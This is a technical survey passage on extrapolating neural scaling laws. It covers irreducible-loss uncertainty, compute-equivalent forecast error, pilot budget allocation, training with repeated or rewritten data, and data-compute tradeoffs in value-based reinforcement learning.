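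Real estimates are about as uncertain as this suggests. *M3* (2026), a paper on a model that generates financial market activity, fits the additive surface to 20 runs covering five model sizes and four amounts of data. The estimated irreducible loss is 5.37, with a 90% interval from 5.07 to 5.53, and the interval for the size exponent runs from 0.28 to 0.49. Both intervals would probably be wider if they included random variation between repeated runs, but the team had only one run at each setting. Nearby forecasts can still be useful when the interval for the irreducible loss is wide, because the exponent adjusts to keep the curve close to the measured runs, as in the toy example.

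Lourie and colleagues tested this by fitting the same law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes (4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters). The fitted curves agreed well near the data and spread apart far from it, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The runs at each size tried different hyperparameters, so each estimate already reflected more tuning than most published sweeps do. With the full set of more than 800 trials per size, forecasts for models of 67, 134 and 268 million parameters had typical errors of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.004 bits per character, so errors did not clearly grow up to eight times the largest fitted size.

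In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, the forecasts get worse when a reader lowers the fit's upper limit from $3 \times 10^{20}$ to $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which drops only the largest budget. The fit then loses its most influential point, covers a narrower range, and has fewer points to show how fast the curve is flattening.

A biased measurement at the top of the range can do as much harm as a missing one. The Delphi team found that some of its mathematical test text had near-copies in the training data. *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)*, a follow-up page, repeats the fit after removing test documents that closely resemble training documents, at three levels of strictness. The curve fitted to the original test set falls more steeply at large compute, because the models have lower loss on text they have memorised. The page treats the strictest version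 as the accurate curve. More runs would not have corrected this error, because every large run had the same bias.

### Which of two designs wins at scale

Developers often extend two curves to choose between two designs, and an error in the estimated irreducible loss can reverse the choice. Suppose design A follows the toy law, with losses of 2.80, 2.30 and 2.05 at 1, 16 and 256 units, and design B does slightly worse at each size, with losses of 2.85, 2.33 and 2.06. Fitting a separate irreducible loss to each design gives 1.77 for B, and the forecasts at 4,096 units are 1.920 for B and 1.925 for A, so B is forecast to do better. If both designs have an irreducible loss of 1.8, B's forecast is 1.930 and A stays ahead.

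Lourie and colleagues encountered this problem when studying where to place normalisation layers in a transformer. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. The original 2017 transformer applied them after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm), and a later version applied them before each block (pre-norm). The field took almost three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test.

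The team asked whether small runs could have given the answer. For pre-norm, it trained 128 randomly chosen settings at each of three sizes, with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune, so the team trained 511, 512 and 128 settings at those sizes. The experiment used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The researchers fitted the two smaller sizes and predicted the largest. Fits with shared and separate irreducible losses predicted it about equally well, so the researchers could not use the held-out test to choose between them.

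They then fitted curves to all three sizes and extended them. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they had trained. When the fits used separate irreducible losses for pre-norm and post-norm, the extended curves showed post-norm overtaking pre-norm at larger scale, but when the fits used a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead and its lead grew with compute.

There is a good argument for using the same irreducible loss for two designs trained on the same text. If that loss comes from the part of the text that nobody could predict, it should not depend on the design. But a fitted value can also reflect the limits of a particular design. *Practical Scaling Laws* treats all the fitted constants as specific to one family of architectures and one training recipe.

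Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune, performed better where they had data, and was favoured by the shared fit. Their choice agrees with what the field later learned from large models, but they already knew that answer, and a team with a new design would not. If the ranking of two designs depends on an assumption that the data can't test, the extrapolation gives little reason to prefer either, and differences within the tested range are better evidence.

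### Distance from the fitted ratio

A forecast can also be far from the data in its ratio of training tokens to parameters. Many teams train every small model at one ratio, such as 20. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows why a surface fitted to such runs is unreliable at other ratios. At a fixed ratio, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink together, so the runs mostly determine their sum rather than each one separately.

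Under the toy law at 16 tokens per parameter, the size and data penalties are each $5{,}051/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, for a total of $10{,}102/\sqrt{N}$. A fit that assigned 9,000 to size and 1,102 to data would match every run at that ratio exactly. At 160 tokens per parameter, however, its predicted excess loss would be 41% too high, because the prediction would include almost no benefit from the extra data.

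Kricheli and colleagues compared two kinds of sweep on models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One used 12 fixed ratios from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 amounts of data. The fixed-ratio sweeps fit their own runs more closely, but their typical error on held-out runs was 0.237, against 0.156 for the grids. The grids predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

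The advantage of grids may be smaller in practice. In comparisons of equally large subsets drawn from 984 published training runs, grids did better than fixed-ratio subsets only 47% of the time. However, those fixed-ratio subsets covered several ratios, and the mathematical argument is strongest when there is only one. For a new sweep, the paper recommends using two ratios that are far apart. In its example, 20 runs split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter pass its test for a well-determined fit.

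### Converting an error in loss into compute

A loss error of 1% is hard to judge until it is expressed as compute. Zhao and Ren invert the power law to get the compute needed for a given excess loss, $C = (A/\epsilon)^{1/\alpha}$, where $\epsilon$ is the excess loss. If a run ends at a loss $L$ above its forecast $\hat L$, then the compute needed to bring it down to the forecast is larger by a factor of

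$$\left(\frac{L - L_0}{\hat L - L_0}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is the compute-equivalent error. It assumes that the true curve has the fitted irreducible loss $L_0$ and exponent $\alpha$.

At 256 units of compute on the toy law, the loss is 2.05 and the excess loss is 0.25. A 0.2% error in loss is 0.0041, or 1.6% of the excess loss. Because the exponent is 0.25, this is equivalent to a difference in compute of about 7% (1.016 to the fourth power is about 1.07). A 1% error in loss is 8.2% of the excess loss, equivalent to a difference in compute of about 40% (37% if the loss ends above the forecast, 41% if it ends below).

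| Compute (units) | Loss | Excess loss | Extra compute for a 0.2% miss | Extra compute for a 1% miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 4% | 20% |
| 256 | 2.05 | 0.25 | 7% | 37% |
| 4,096 | 1.93 | 0.13 | 13% | 77% |
| 65,536 | 1.86 | 0.06 | 26% | 184% |

The same percentage error in predicted loss corresponds to a larger error in compute as scale grows, because less of the loss is left to remove. A forecast method that stays within 1% of the loss at every scale therefore becomes less accurate for budgeting as runs get larger.

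Language models have smaller exponents than the toy law, so the same error in loss corresponds to an even larger error in compute. The refitted Chinchilla surface of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss of about 1.98 at Chinchilla's compute, with an excess of 0.16 and an exponent of 0.178. At that point, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to changing the compute by about 15%, and a 1% error is equivalent to nearly doubling it. Marin's 0.2% error for its largest Delphi run is still a good result by this measure. Choshen and colleagues took 4% as the best accuracy worth expecting, and an error of that size corresponds to a factor of three in compute even on the toy law at 256 units.

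The conversion also shows how large an error a wrong irreducible loss causes. The curve with an irreducible loss of 1.7 predicts a loss of 2.03 at 256 units, but under the true law, reaching that loss takes 46% more compute. At 4,096 units the curve predicts 1.88, which actually takes 6.4 times the compute. No amount of compute would reach the loss it predicts at 65,536 units.

The compute-equivalent error limits how small an improvement a developer can detect from forecasts. If the forecasts for two recipes could each be wrong by the equivalent of 40% of the compute, the developer cannot reliably identify a recipe that saves 20%, but could easily identify one like Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe, which has a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times. Errors that affect both recipes equally cancel in the comparison, so developers may be able to detect somewhat smaller improvements than the individual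 errors suggest.

### Intervals around a forecast

A forecaster can report a range instead of a single number. The usual method measures how sensitive the forecast is to each fitted constant and combines this with the uncertainty of the constants. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) computes the variance of a forecast as $\sigma^2 = J^\top \Sigma J$, where $J$ holds the sensitivities at the extrapolated point and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the fitted constants. The interval extends a multiple of $\sigma$ on either side of the forecast. It widens with distance, but it assumes that the fitted formula is correct.

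That assumption can make the intervals far too narrow. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi generated artificial losses resembling those of Pythia, a public family of language models. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the losses at held-out larger scales only 61% of the time.

Their alternative is conformal prediction. The forecaster sets some runs aside, measures how far the fitted curve misses them, and makes the interval wide enough to have covered a chosen share of those misses. With a target of 90%, it covered 89.7%. The method works even if the formula is wrong, provided the misses on the set-aside runs resemble the miss on the new run. That is doubtful for a run 300 times larger than any of them, and the test used artificial data, so the result is stronger evidence against the ordinary intervals than for conformal prediction.

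### How to divide a pilot budget

Some runs affect the forecast more than others, so a team can plan its small runs to make the forecast as accurate as possible. Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for this. After $M_j$ random hyperparameter trials at model size $j$, the gap between the best run's loss and the lowest attainable loss is proportional to $M_j^{-2/\gamma_j}$, where $\gamma_j$, the effective number of hyperparameters, falls as models grow.

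The rule multiplies each shortfall by the size of the run's weight in the forecast, adds them up, and minimises the total for a fixed compute budget. If one run at size $j$ costs $N_j$ and shortfalls are otherwise similar across sizes, the best number of runs is

$$M_j \propto \left(\frac{|h_j|}{\lambda\,\gamma_j N_j}\right)^{\gamma_j/(\gamma_j+2)},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the runs use up the budget. A size gets more runs if it has a large weight, if its runs are cheap, or if it is hard to tune. The effect of $\gamma$ is large. By their calculation, 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters get as close to the best loss as 14 runs with one, or 858 with three.

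In their example, a team trains models at four evenly spaced sizes and forecasts one step beyond the largest. A run at each size costs four times as much as a run at the size below. From the smallest size to the largest, the weights have absolute values of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The two smaller sizes have two effective hyperparameters, and the two larger sizes have one. For a budget that covers 1,000 runs at the smallest size, their equations give roughly the following plan.

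| Size | Cost per run | Weight (absolute) | Runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | 0.5 | 99 | 10% |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 1 | Under 1% |
| Third | 16 | 0.5 | 13 | 21% |
| Largest | 64 | 1 | 11 | 68% |

Most of the runs are at the smallest scales, where each one takes little compute and tuning is hard, but most of the compute goes to the largest. This fits with Choshen and colleagues' finding, from more than 1,000 fitted scaling laws, that forecasts are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the target. They also found that several small runs can be more useful than one large run, because repeated runs vary so much.

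Lourie and colleagues leave testing the rule for future work. The rule gives the second size zero weight, which looks risky. That weight is zero only because the calculation assumes a straight line, which requires a known irreducible loss. When the forecaster has to estimate that loss, they need the runs in the middle of the range to measure how quickly the curve is flattening, and a single untuned run there could spoil the estimate. The rule also ignores random variation between runs, and it needs the effective number of hyperparameters at each size before the sweep begins. A cautious team would probably follow the plan for the other sizes and spend a few percent of the budget on tuning the second.

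## Does the frontier hold when data runs short?

A frontier fitted to single-pass runs stops being a good forecast once the compute budget requires more text than the developer has. The large run must then repeat data, which no run in the sweep did, so a better fit to the sweep can't fix the forecast.

When a model trains on its data only once, the number of tokens it processes equals the number of unique tokens it sees. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the two. With $U$ unique tokens and $K$ epochs (full passes over the data), the model processes $D = KU$ tokens. Compute is still about $6ND$, but the loss depends on $U$ and $K$ separately.

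At 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 5 trillion tokens is enough to train a 250-billion-parameter model in one pass, which takes about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. To use more compute, a developer has to train a larger model, repeat the text or find more text.

### A frontier that bends

An astronomy study shows the effect outside language. In *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra*, Różański and Ting (2025) trained transformers to imitate a slow physics calculation that gives a star's spectrum from its temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition. They had 100,000 calculated spectra. At each compute budget, they selected the model with the lowest mean squared error on spectra kept out of training.

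The error falls steeply along this frontier, with an exponent of 0.87. Ten times the compute cuts the error about sevenfold if the model is 3.8 times as large and there are 2.5 times as many spectra. The loss of language models falls far more slowly, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly, whereas the spectra come from a deterministic calculation and the formula for their error has no irreducible part.

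The exponent holds only below about $10^{17}$ FLOP, where the models do not see repeated examples. Every tenfold increase in compute requires 2.5 times as many spectra, so a fixed dataset eventually runs out. The exponent fails above that point even though the repeats were not exact copies, since each training step used 1,024 wavelengths chosen at random from each spectrum's grid of 22,315. Astronomers could calculate more spectra, so the limit depends on the compute needed to run the physics code as much as on the model.

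### What a repeated token is worth

The usual correction for repeated data comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 language models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. For a fixed compute budget, training on the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. Further repeats helped less and less.

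They turned this into a discount. The effective number of tokens, which replaces $D$ in Hoffmann and colleagues' surface, is

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. Lecture slides by Lyu (2026) give the fitted value as about 15.39. Two passes are then worth 1.97 passes of fresh text, four are worth 3.73, sixteen 10.6 and forty 15.2. Unlimited repetition is worth only 16.4. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out, even infinite compute yields no more effective data than that.

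Under the toy law, suppose a team has only 6.5 billion tokens, exactly enough for the best run at 16 units of compute ($1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP). The table compares unlimited fresh text, a single pass over the 6.5 billion tokens with a model that grows with compute, and the best mix of model size and repeats under the discount. It leaves out a similar discount that Muennighoff and colleagues apply to excess parameters.

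| Compute (units) | Loss with fresh text | Loss with one pass | Best loss with repeats | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.300 | 2.300 | 2.300 | 1 |
| 256 | 2.050 | 2.113 | 2.054 | About 4 |
| 4,096 | 1.925 | 2.066 | 1.938 | About 12 |
| 65,536 | 1.863 | 2.054 | 1.888 | About 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.800 | 2.050 | 1.862 | Unlimited |

At 256 units the single-pass forecast is still almost right, because four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. This may be why Uslu and colleagues' jet forecasts held up through nearly three passes over their data. At 65,536 units the forecast is only 0.025 too low, but the team would need practically unlimited compute to reach the forecast value.

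Lyu objects that the discount curve fits the measurements imperfectly and gives a repeat the same relative value regardless of corpus size. His slides present a theoretical analysis of linear regression in which larger datasets can be repeated more.

The discount has also done little to improve predictions for image models. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fitted two laws to low-compute runs on each of seven image and video datasets and predicted the accuracy of runs with more compute. One law used only compute and the other effective data. The compute-only law had a mean error of 4.25 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.88 on YFCC15M, compared with 4.19 and 1.55 for the effective-data law. On the other five datasets, the two laws' mean errors differed by less than 0.05 points.

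### When larger models get worse

The discount can reduce a repeated token's value to zero but never make it negative. Real models, however, overfit when they memorise details of the training text that don't carry over to new text, and their loss on new text rises. A larger model has more capacity to memorise.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) places the change between four and ten passes over the data. It compares models trained on fresh text, on 250 million tokens four times, and on 100 million tokens ten times, with the same total number of tokens processed in each case. It also varies how many times the text goes through the same layers of the network. With fresh text or four passes, going through the layers one to two times worked best at every budget. With ten passes, making the model larger eventually raised the loss, and the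 best setting shifted towards more reuse of the layers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), by Lovelace and colleagues, measures the penalty for repeating text. For each run on repeated text, this is the measured loss minus the loss that the additive surface predicts if every repeat counts as new text. The penalty grows faster than linearly with both the number of repeats and the ratio of model capacity to unique data. It is zero for a single pass, so the law then reduces exactly to the additive surface. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a more flexible version predicted the loss better at repeat counts left out of the fit, so the exact shape of the penalty is still open.

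Even if a team stops each run at its lowest loss, extra parameters may reduce that loss very little. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) trained models of many sizes on 100 million tokens and fitted the lowest loss each one reached. The excess over an assumed floor of 1.25 was proportional to model size to the power −0.024, so ten times the parameters removed only about 5% of it. The best number of epochs roughly halved with each tenfold increase in model size.

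### One formula with three penalties

*Practical Scaling Laws*, from May 2026, puts all of this into one formula. In the notation used here, with $D$ for tokens processed and $U$ for unique tokens, it is

$$L = E + (L_{\text{max}} - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}.$$

The three parts of $h$ penalize too small a model, too little training and overfitting. $L_{\text{max}}$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for text is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. When $h$ is small, the loss is close to $E$ plus a multiple of $h$, which is Hoffmann and colleagues' surface with an extra term. When $h$ is large, the loss levels off at $L_{\text{max}}$, whereas the additive surface goes to infinity as the data shrinks.

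With unlimited training on a fixed corpus, the second penalty vanishes and the other two pull in opposite directions. The best model size is where they balance:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha\,a\,U^{\delta}}{\gamma\,c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}.$$

When data is limited, models above a certain size do worse, however much compute the team spends. In an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

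To test the formula, the paper refits it to five published collections of language-model runs, leaving out roughly the tenth of each that used the most compute, and then predicts the losses of the runs it left out. The table gives the root mean square error in the logarithm of the loss, where 0.01 is an error of about 1%.

| Collection of runs | Hoffmann form | Muennighoff form | Three-penalty form |
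|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff, repeated text | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Gadre, overtrained models | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Porian, learning-rate schedule like Kaplan's | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Farseer | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

A second test left out the runs with the most data instead, and the three-penalty form again had the lowest error on every collection. On Muennighoff's runs, its error was 0.046, compared with 0.109 and 0.069 for the other two forms.

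Only Muennighoff's collection contains repeated text. The new formula forecast the expensive runs there more accurately than its rivals did, but it was still off by about 6%. It was off by about as much on Porian's expensive runs, which were single-pass, and by no more than 1.4% on those in the other three single-pass collections.

The formula also did worse than Muennighoff's form in one of the paper's own experiments, which trained small transformers repeatedly on a collection of children's stories, the kind of problem the formula is meant for. On the runs that used the most compute, the formula's error was 0.183 and Muennighoff's was 0.079, and Muennighoff's form won 94% of comparisons on resampled data. Elsewhere, the new formula beat Muennighoff's form in 92% of comparisons on the repeated-text runs but only 62% on Porian's. The paper counts both results as statistically significant,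 but the 200 resamples in each comparison all come from the same runs, so they are weak evidence of how the formulas would rank on a new collection.

### When data costs more than compute

A team can also use the fitted formula to divide a budget between buying data and training on it. At the best division, the last dollar lowers the loss equally whether the team spends it on a larger model, more unique data or longer training, since otherwise the team could gain by moving money to the option that lowers the loss more. *Practical Scaling Laws* shows that this problem has a single solution, and works through an example in which the total budget is fixed and the price of data rises. The first column gives the price of a token in FLOP.

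| Price of data | Best model size | Unique tokens | Passes | Loss | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| $10^{10}$ (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| $10^{12}$ (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| $10^{13}$ (expert labels or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

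At the price of web text, a team can buy about a third as much text and train on it nearly three times with no measurable increase in loss. Beyond that point, more expensive data means a smaller model and a higher loss.

The direction is believable, but the numbers are not forecasts, because the overfitting constants were chosen to make the penalty matter at this scale and were not fitted to runs. The figure of 1,250 passes also depends on defining loss as the lowest value at any point in training. Under that definition, extra passes can never hurt, and the overfitting penalty depends only on model size and unique data. Lovelace and colleagues found a penalty that grows faster than the number of repeats, so a team that trains to the end of its schedule should not expect to make 1,250 passes without harm.

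### Growing the model on a fixed corpus

*Practical Scaling Laws* assumes one training recipe throughout. If the recipe changes with scale, the best model size may not stop growing. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) describe a scaling law that their group at Q Labs published in October 2026. They trained transformers on fixed datasets, varying model size, unique tokens and epochs, and found that the best model size keeps growing with compute.

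The main change to the recipe is weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* that earlier work on fixed data and unlimited compute had put the best weight decay at about 30 times the standard value. Vegesna and colleagues fit power laws that set weight decay from the amount of unique data, model size and the number of epochs. The best value rises steeply with model size and the number of epochs.

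They also average the predictions of several models, a method known as ensembling. Some of these are snapshots from a single run, which add no training compute, and others are separate runs, each of which costs as much as the first. The law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UK)^{\beta}} + P\,(K-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa} - \frac{F}{N^{\nu}U^{\epsilon}K^{\rho}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{\mu},$$

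where $M$ is the number of models averaged. The first three terms are the additive surface, the fourth is the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, and the last is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for one model and approaches a ceiling as $M$ grows.

The team tested the rule for choosing settings at 16 times the compute of the fitted runs. The rule came within 0.01 of the best loss along every axis they tried, while each earlier rule of thumb failed on at least one. On the toy law at 256 units, an error of 0.01 is equivalent to about 17% of the compute. This is good evidence that weight decay can be extrapolated a modest distance. The team did not directly test the recommended model size, which comes from the loss formula.

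When extended to a corpus of 5 trillion tokens and $10^{29}$ FLOP, that formula gives a recommended model size of well over a quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times what Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would give. One of the datasets in the fits had 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of that corpus. Small errors in the exponents would change the answer greatly in so long an extrapolation, as they did when Porian and colleagues extended Kaplan-like fits by a factor of 23,000.

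The headline parameter count also sums over every model in the ensemble, so no single network has to be that large. At $6ND$ FLOP per run, $10^{29}$ FLOP would cover only about two passes over the data if every counted parameter belonged to a separately trained model. Vegesna and colleagues expect several epochs for each model, so the total probably includes multiple snapshots from the same run.

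*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* reports the opposite, that larger models needed fewer epochs. The disagreement may come from regularisation (weight decay and similar methods that limit memorising). This matters for extrapolation because the frontier flattens early under a fixed recipe but keeps falling for longer under one that adapts to repetition. The gain is not limited to text. Satheesh and colleagues report that a recipe designed for repeated data matched baseline models trained on up to 56 times more unique data for molecules, and 24 times more for DNA and crystal structures.

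### Rewriting the text instead of repeating it

A developer can also train on both the original documents and versions rewritten by a language model, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the training text should be rewritten and whether small runs can predict the answer.

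Their law keeps the two penalty terms of the additive surface and makes them the same for every mixture. Only the irreducible loss and a penalty for repeating natural text depend on the rewritten fraction $r$. Every mixture therefore has the same frontier shape at a different height, so runs with one mixture can inform forecasts for another.

The best fraction still changes with compute, because rewriting uses compute too. Roberts and colleagues count $4N_r$ FLOP for each rewritten token, where $N_r$ is the size of the rewriting model, and $6N$ FLOP for training a model of size $N$ on that token. With their 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, producing a token takes more than five times as much compute as training a 200-million-parameter model on it, but only about 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter one. On the Paloma benchmark, the estimated best fraction rises from under 10% at $3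 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to 32% at $10^{22}$.

Natural text was plentiful in the first set of experiments. The second set used a fixed corpus of 5 billion tokens and measured compute by the number of passes over the corpus it allowed.

| Experiment | Runs in the fit | Runs kept for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful text | Eleven rewritten fractions from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP; natural text only at $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ | All eleven fractions at $10^{21}$ FLOP; four fractions at $10^{22}$ |
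| Fixed corpus | Budgets worth 3 to 18 passes, six fractions, models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters | Budgets worth 21 and 24 passes |

The largest validation run, with 22 billion parameters, used the predicted best fraction, and its final loss was 1.1% below the forecast. Roberts and colleagues call this a 33-fold extrapolation from the largest compute budget used for natural text. The full sets of runs on mixtures stopped at $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so for mixtures the extrapolation is closer to 110-fold.

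The results also supported the choice of fraction. Of the four runs at $10^{22}$ FLOP, the one with 32% rewritten text had the lowest loss on Paloma, at 0.983 bits per byte. That is about 7% below the 1.061 of the run on natural text alone, a gap far larger than the forecast error. But the other two runs used 50% and 100% rewritten text, so the test can't show whether 20% or 40% would have done better, and all four used the same model size and amount of data.

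With the fixed corpus, models trained only on natural text overfitted once the budget exceeded three passes. Each rewriter here was the same size as the model trained on its rewrites. It had trained on the same 5 billion tokens, with light fine-tuning on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. Even so, mixtures that included its rewrites beat the best natural-text run at every model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best fraction of rewrites in the mixture rose from 13% at 3 passes to 71% at 24.

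The law predicted the loss at 21 and 24 passes to within 0.74%, but this extrapolates only a third beyond the largest compute budget used to fit it. It was less accurate at predicting the best mixture for the largest model. At 24 passes it predicted 47% instead of 71%, and using 47% raised the loss by 1.14%.

The accounting also favours rewriting at small budgets, because Roberts and colleagues leave out the compute for training the rewriter. In the fixed-corpus experiment, that compute equals one pass by the target model. Counting it would add a third to a budget of 3 passes but only about 4% to a budget of 24. The gain from rewriting also varies with the text, and was smaller on a second corpus.

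## Can the trade between data and compute be predicted in reinforcement learning?

The trade between data and compute is partly predictable. In simulated control tasks, small sweeps have predicted an agent's data requirements with typical errors of 10% to 18%. They are much less reliable for finding the single best way to divide a budget between the two.

After each action the agent receives a reward, and the total reward over an episode is its return. In value-based methods, a neural network called the Q-network estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. The agent stores its experience, and training draws random batches from the store. For a step with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training shrinks the error

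$$\left(r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $a'$ is the agent's next action and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The network therefore learns partly from its own earlier estimates, which can make training unstable.

Because the stored experience stays available, a developer can set the updates-to-data ratio (UTD), written $\sigma$ below, to one gradient step per new piece of experience, eight steps per piece, or one step per thousand pieces.

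### A toy frontier

Suppose an agent reaches its target return after $D = 1 + 1/\sigma$ units of experience, so it needs at least one unit however large $\sigma$ is. With a fixed batch size, compute is proportional to the number of gradient steps, so $C = \sigma D = \sigma + 1$. The last column counts one unit of data as 4 units of compute.

| UTD | Data | Compute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
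| 1 | 2.000 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 1.250 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 1.125 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 1.063 | 17 | 21.3 |

The data and compute columns show the data-compute frontier for this level of return. Raising the UTD from 1 to 2 reduces data by 25% and increases compute by 50%. Raising it from 4 to 8 reduces data by only 10% and increases compute by 80%.

At this price, a UTD of 2 is cheapest, though 1 and 4 cost only 11% more. In this example, the cheapest UTD is always the square root of the price of data, so it doubles when that price quadruples.

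### Fitting the frontier to real agents

Rybkin and colleagues found that real agents follow curves of this shape. They used 12 tasks from three suites of simulated control problems: four from OpenAI Gym, seven from DeepMind Control and one from IsaacGym, which simulates robots in parallel on a graphics chip. Each suite had its own value-based algorithm. For a target return $J$, they modelled the data needed as a minimum plus a power law in UTD:

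$$D_J(\sigma) = D_J^{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta_J}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_J}.$$

Compute follows from it. With $N$ parameters and a batch size of $B$,

$$C_J(\sigma) = 10\,N\,B(\sigma)\,\sigma\,D_J(\sigma).$$

The factor is 10 instead of the 6 used for language models because each update of the Q-network takes three forward passes and one backward pass.

The toy example held batch size fixed, but a real agent does badly if its batch size and learning rate stay the same at every UTD. Each stored step enters training about $\sigma B$ times on average. For a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, the fitted batch size at a UTD of 0.25 is 1,088, so each step is used about 270 times. Keeping that batch size at a UTD of 8 would raise the number to about 8,700, and the network would overfit to old experience. The fitted batch size at that UTD is 208, which lowers the number to about 1,700.

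High UTDs also cause plasticity loss, in which a network that has taken many large steps becomes worse at learning new targets. A lower learning rate reduces this effect. In supervised training, the best batch size and learning rate depend on each other, but here they were almost uncorrelated when UTD varied. Rybkin and colleagues could therefore tune them separately and fit each as a power law in UTD, with one exponent shared by all tasks in a suite and a different constant for each task.

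The published fits show how different two suites can be. The last two columns follow from the fitted formulas.

| Suite | Best batch size | Best learning rate | Data needed, as a multiple of the minimum | Data, UTD 1 to 8 | Compute, UTD 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | $\propto \sigma^{-0.47}$ | $\propto \sigma^{-0.26}$ | $1 + (0.45/\sigma)^{0.74}$ | 28% less | 2.2 times |
| OpenAI Gym | $\propto \sigma^{-0.33}$ | $\propto \sigma^{-0.30}$ | $1 + (4.02/\sigma)^{0.69}$ | 55% less | 1.8 times |

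Compute rises far less than eightfold because the agent needs less data and trains on smaller batches. On Gym, lowering the updates-to-data (UTD) ratio below 1 saves very little compute because the agent then needs more data.

### Three planning problems and a workflow

A planner can put three questions to the fitted frontier.

1. How little data will reach the target within a compute limit? The answer is the highest UTD that stays within the limit. In the toy example, a limit of 5 units of compute allows a UTD of 4, which needs 1.25 units of data.
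2. How little compute will reach the target within a data limit? Here the planner picks the lowest UTD that keeps to the limit. With 1.5 units of data, the toy agent needs a UTD of 2 and 3 units of compute.
3. What is the best return for a combined budget, $F = C + \delta D$? The planner draws a frontier for each of several returns and finds the highest return whose frontier the budget line still touches. With 9 units and data at a price of 4, the toy target is just affordable.

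The third problem needs a forecast of which UTD will be best at budgets nobody has tried. Returns are a poor scale for this because their size depends on how the task's designers chose to hand out rewards, and they can jump. Rybkin and colleagues instead fitted the best UTD as a power law in the budget $F$. On DeepMind Control it falls as $F^{-0.53}$, so a budget ten times as large calls for a UTD about 3.4 times lower. (Their appendix prints exactly the same law for Gym, constants included, which may be a copying error.)

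The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. At several UTDs, sweep batch size and learning rate.
2. Estimate the best value of each by bootstrapping over random seeds, because a setting can look best by luck.
3. Fit both values as power laws in UTD.
4. With those settings, run agents over a range of UTDs that spans at least a factor of 16.
5. Fit the data formula to the results.
6. Repeat the fit for several target returns, then fit the best UTD against budget.
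7. Use the fitted laws to choose settings for a larger amount of data, compute or total budget.

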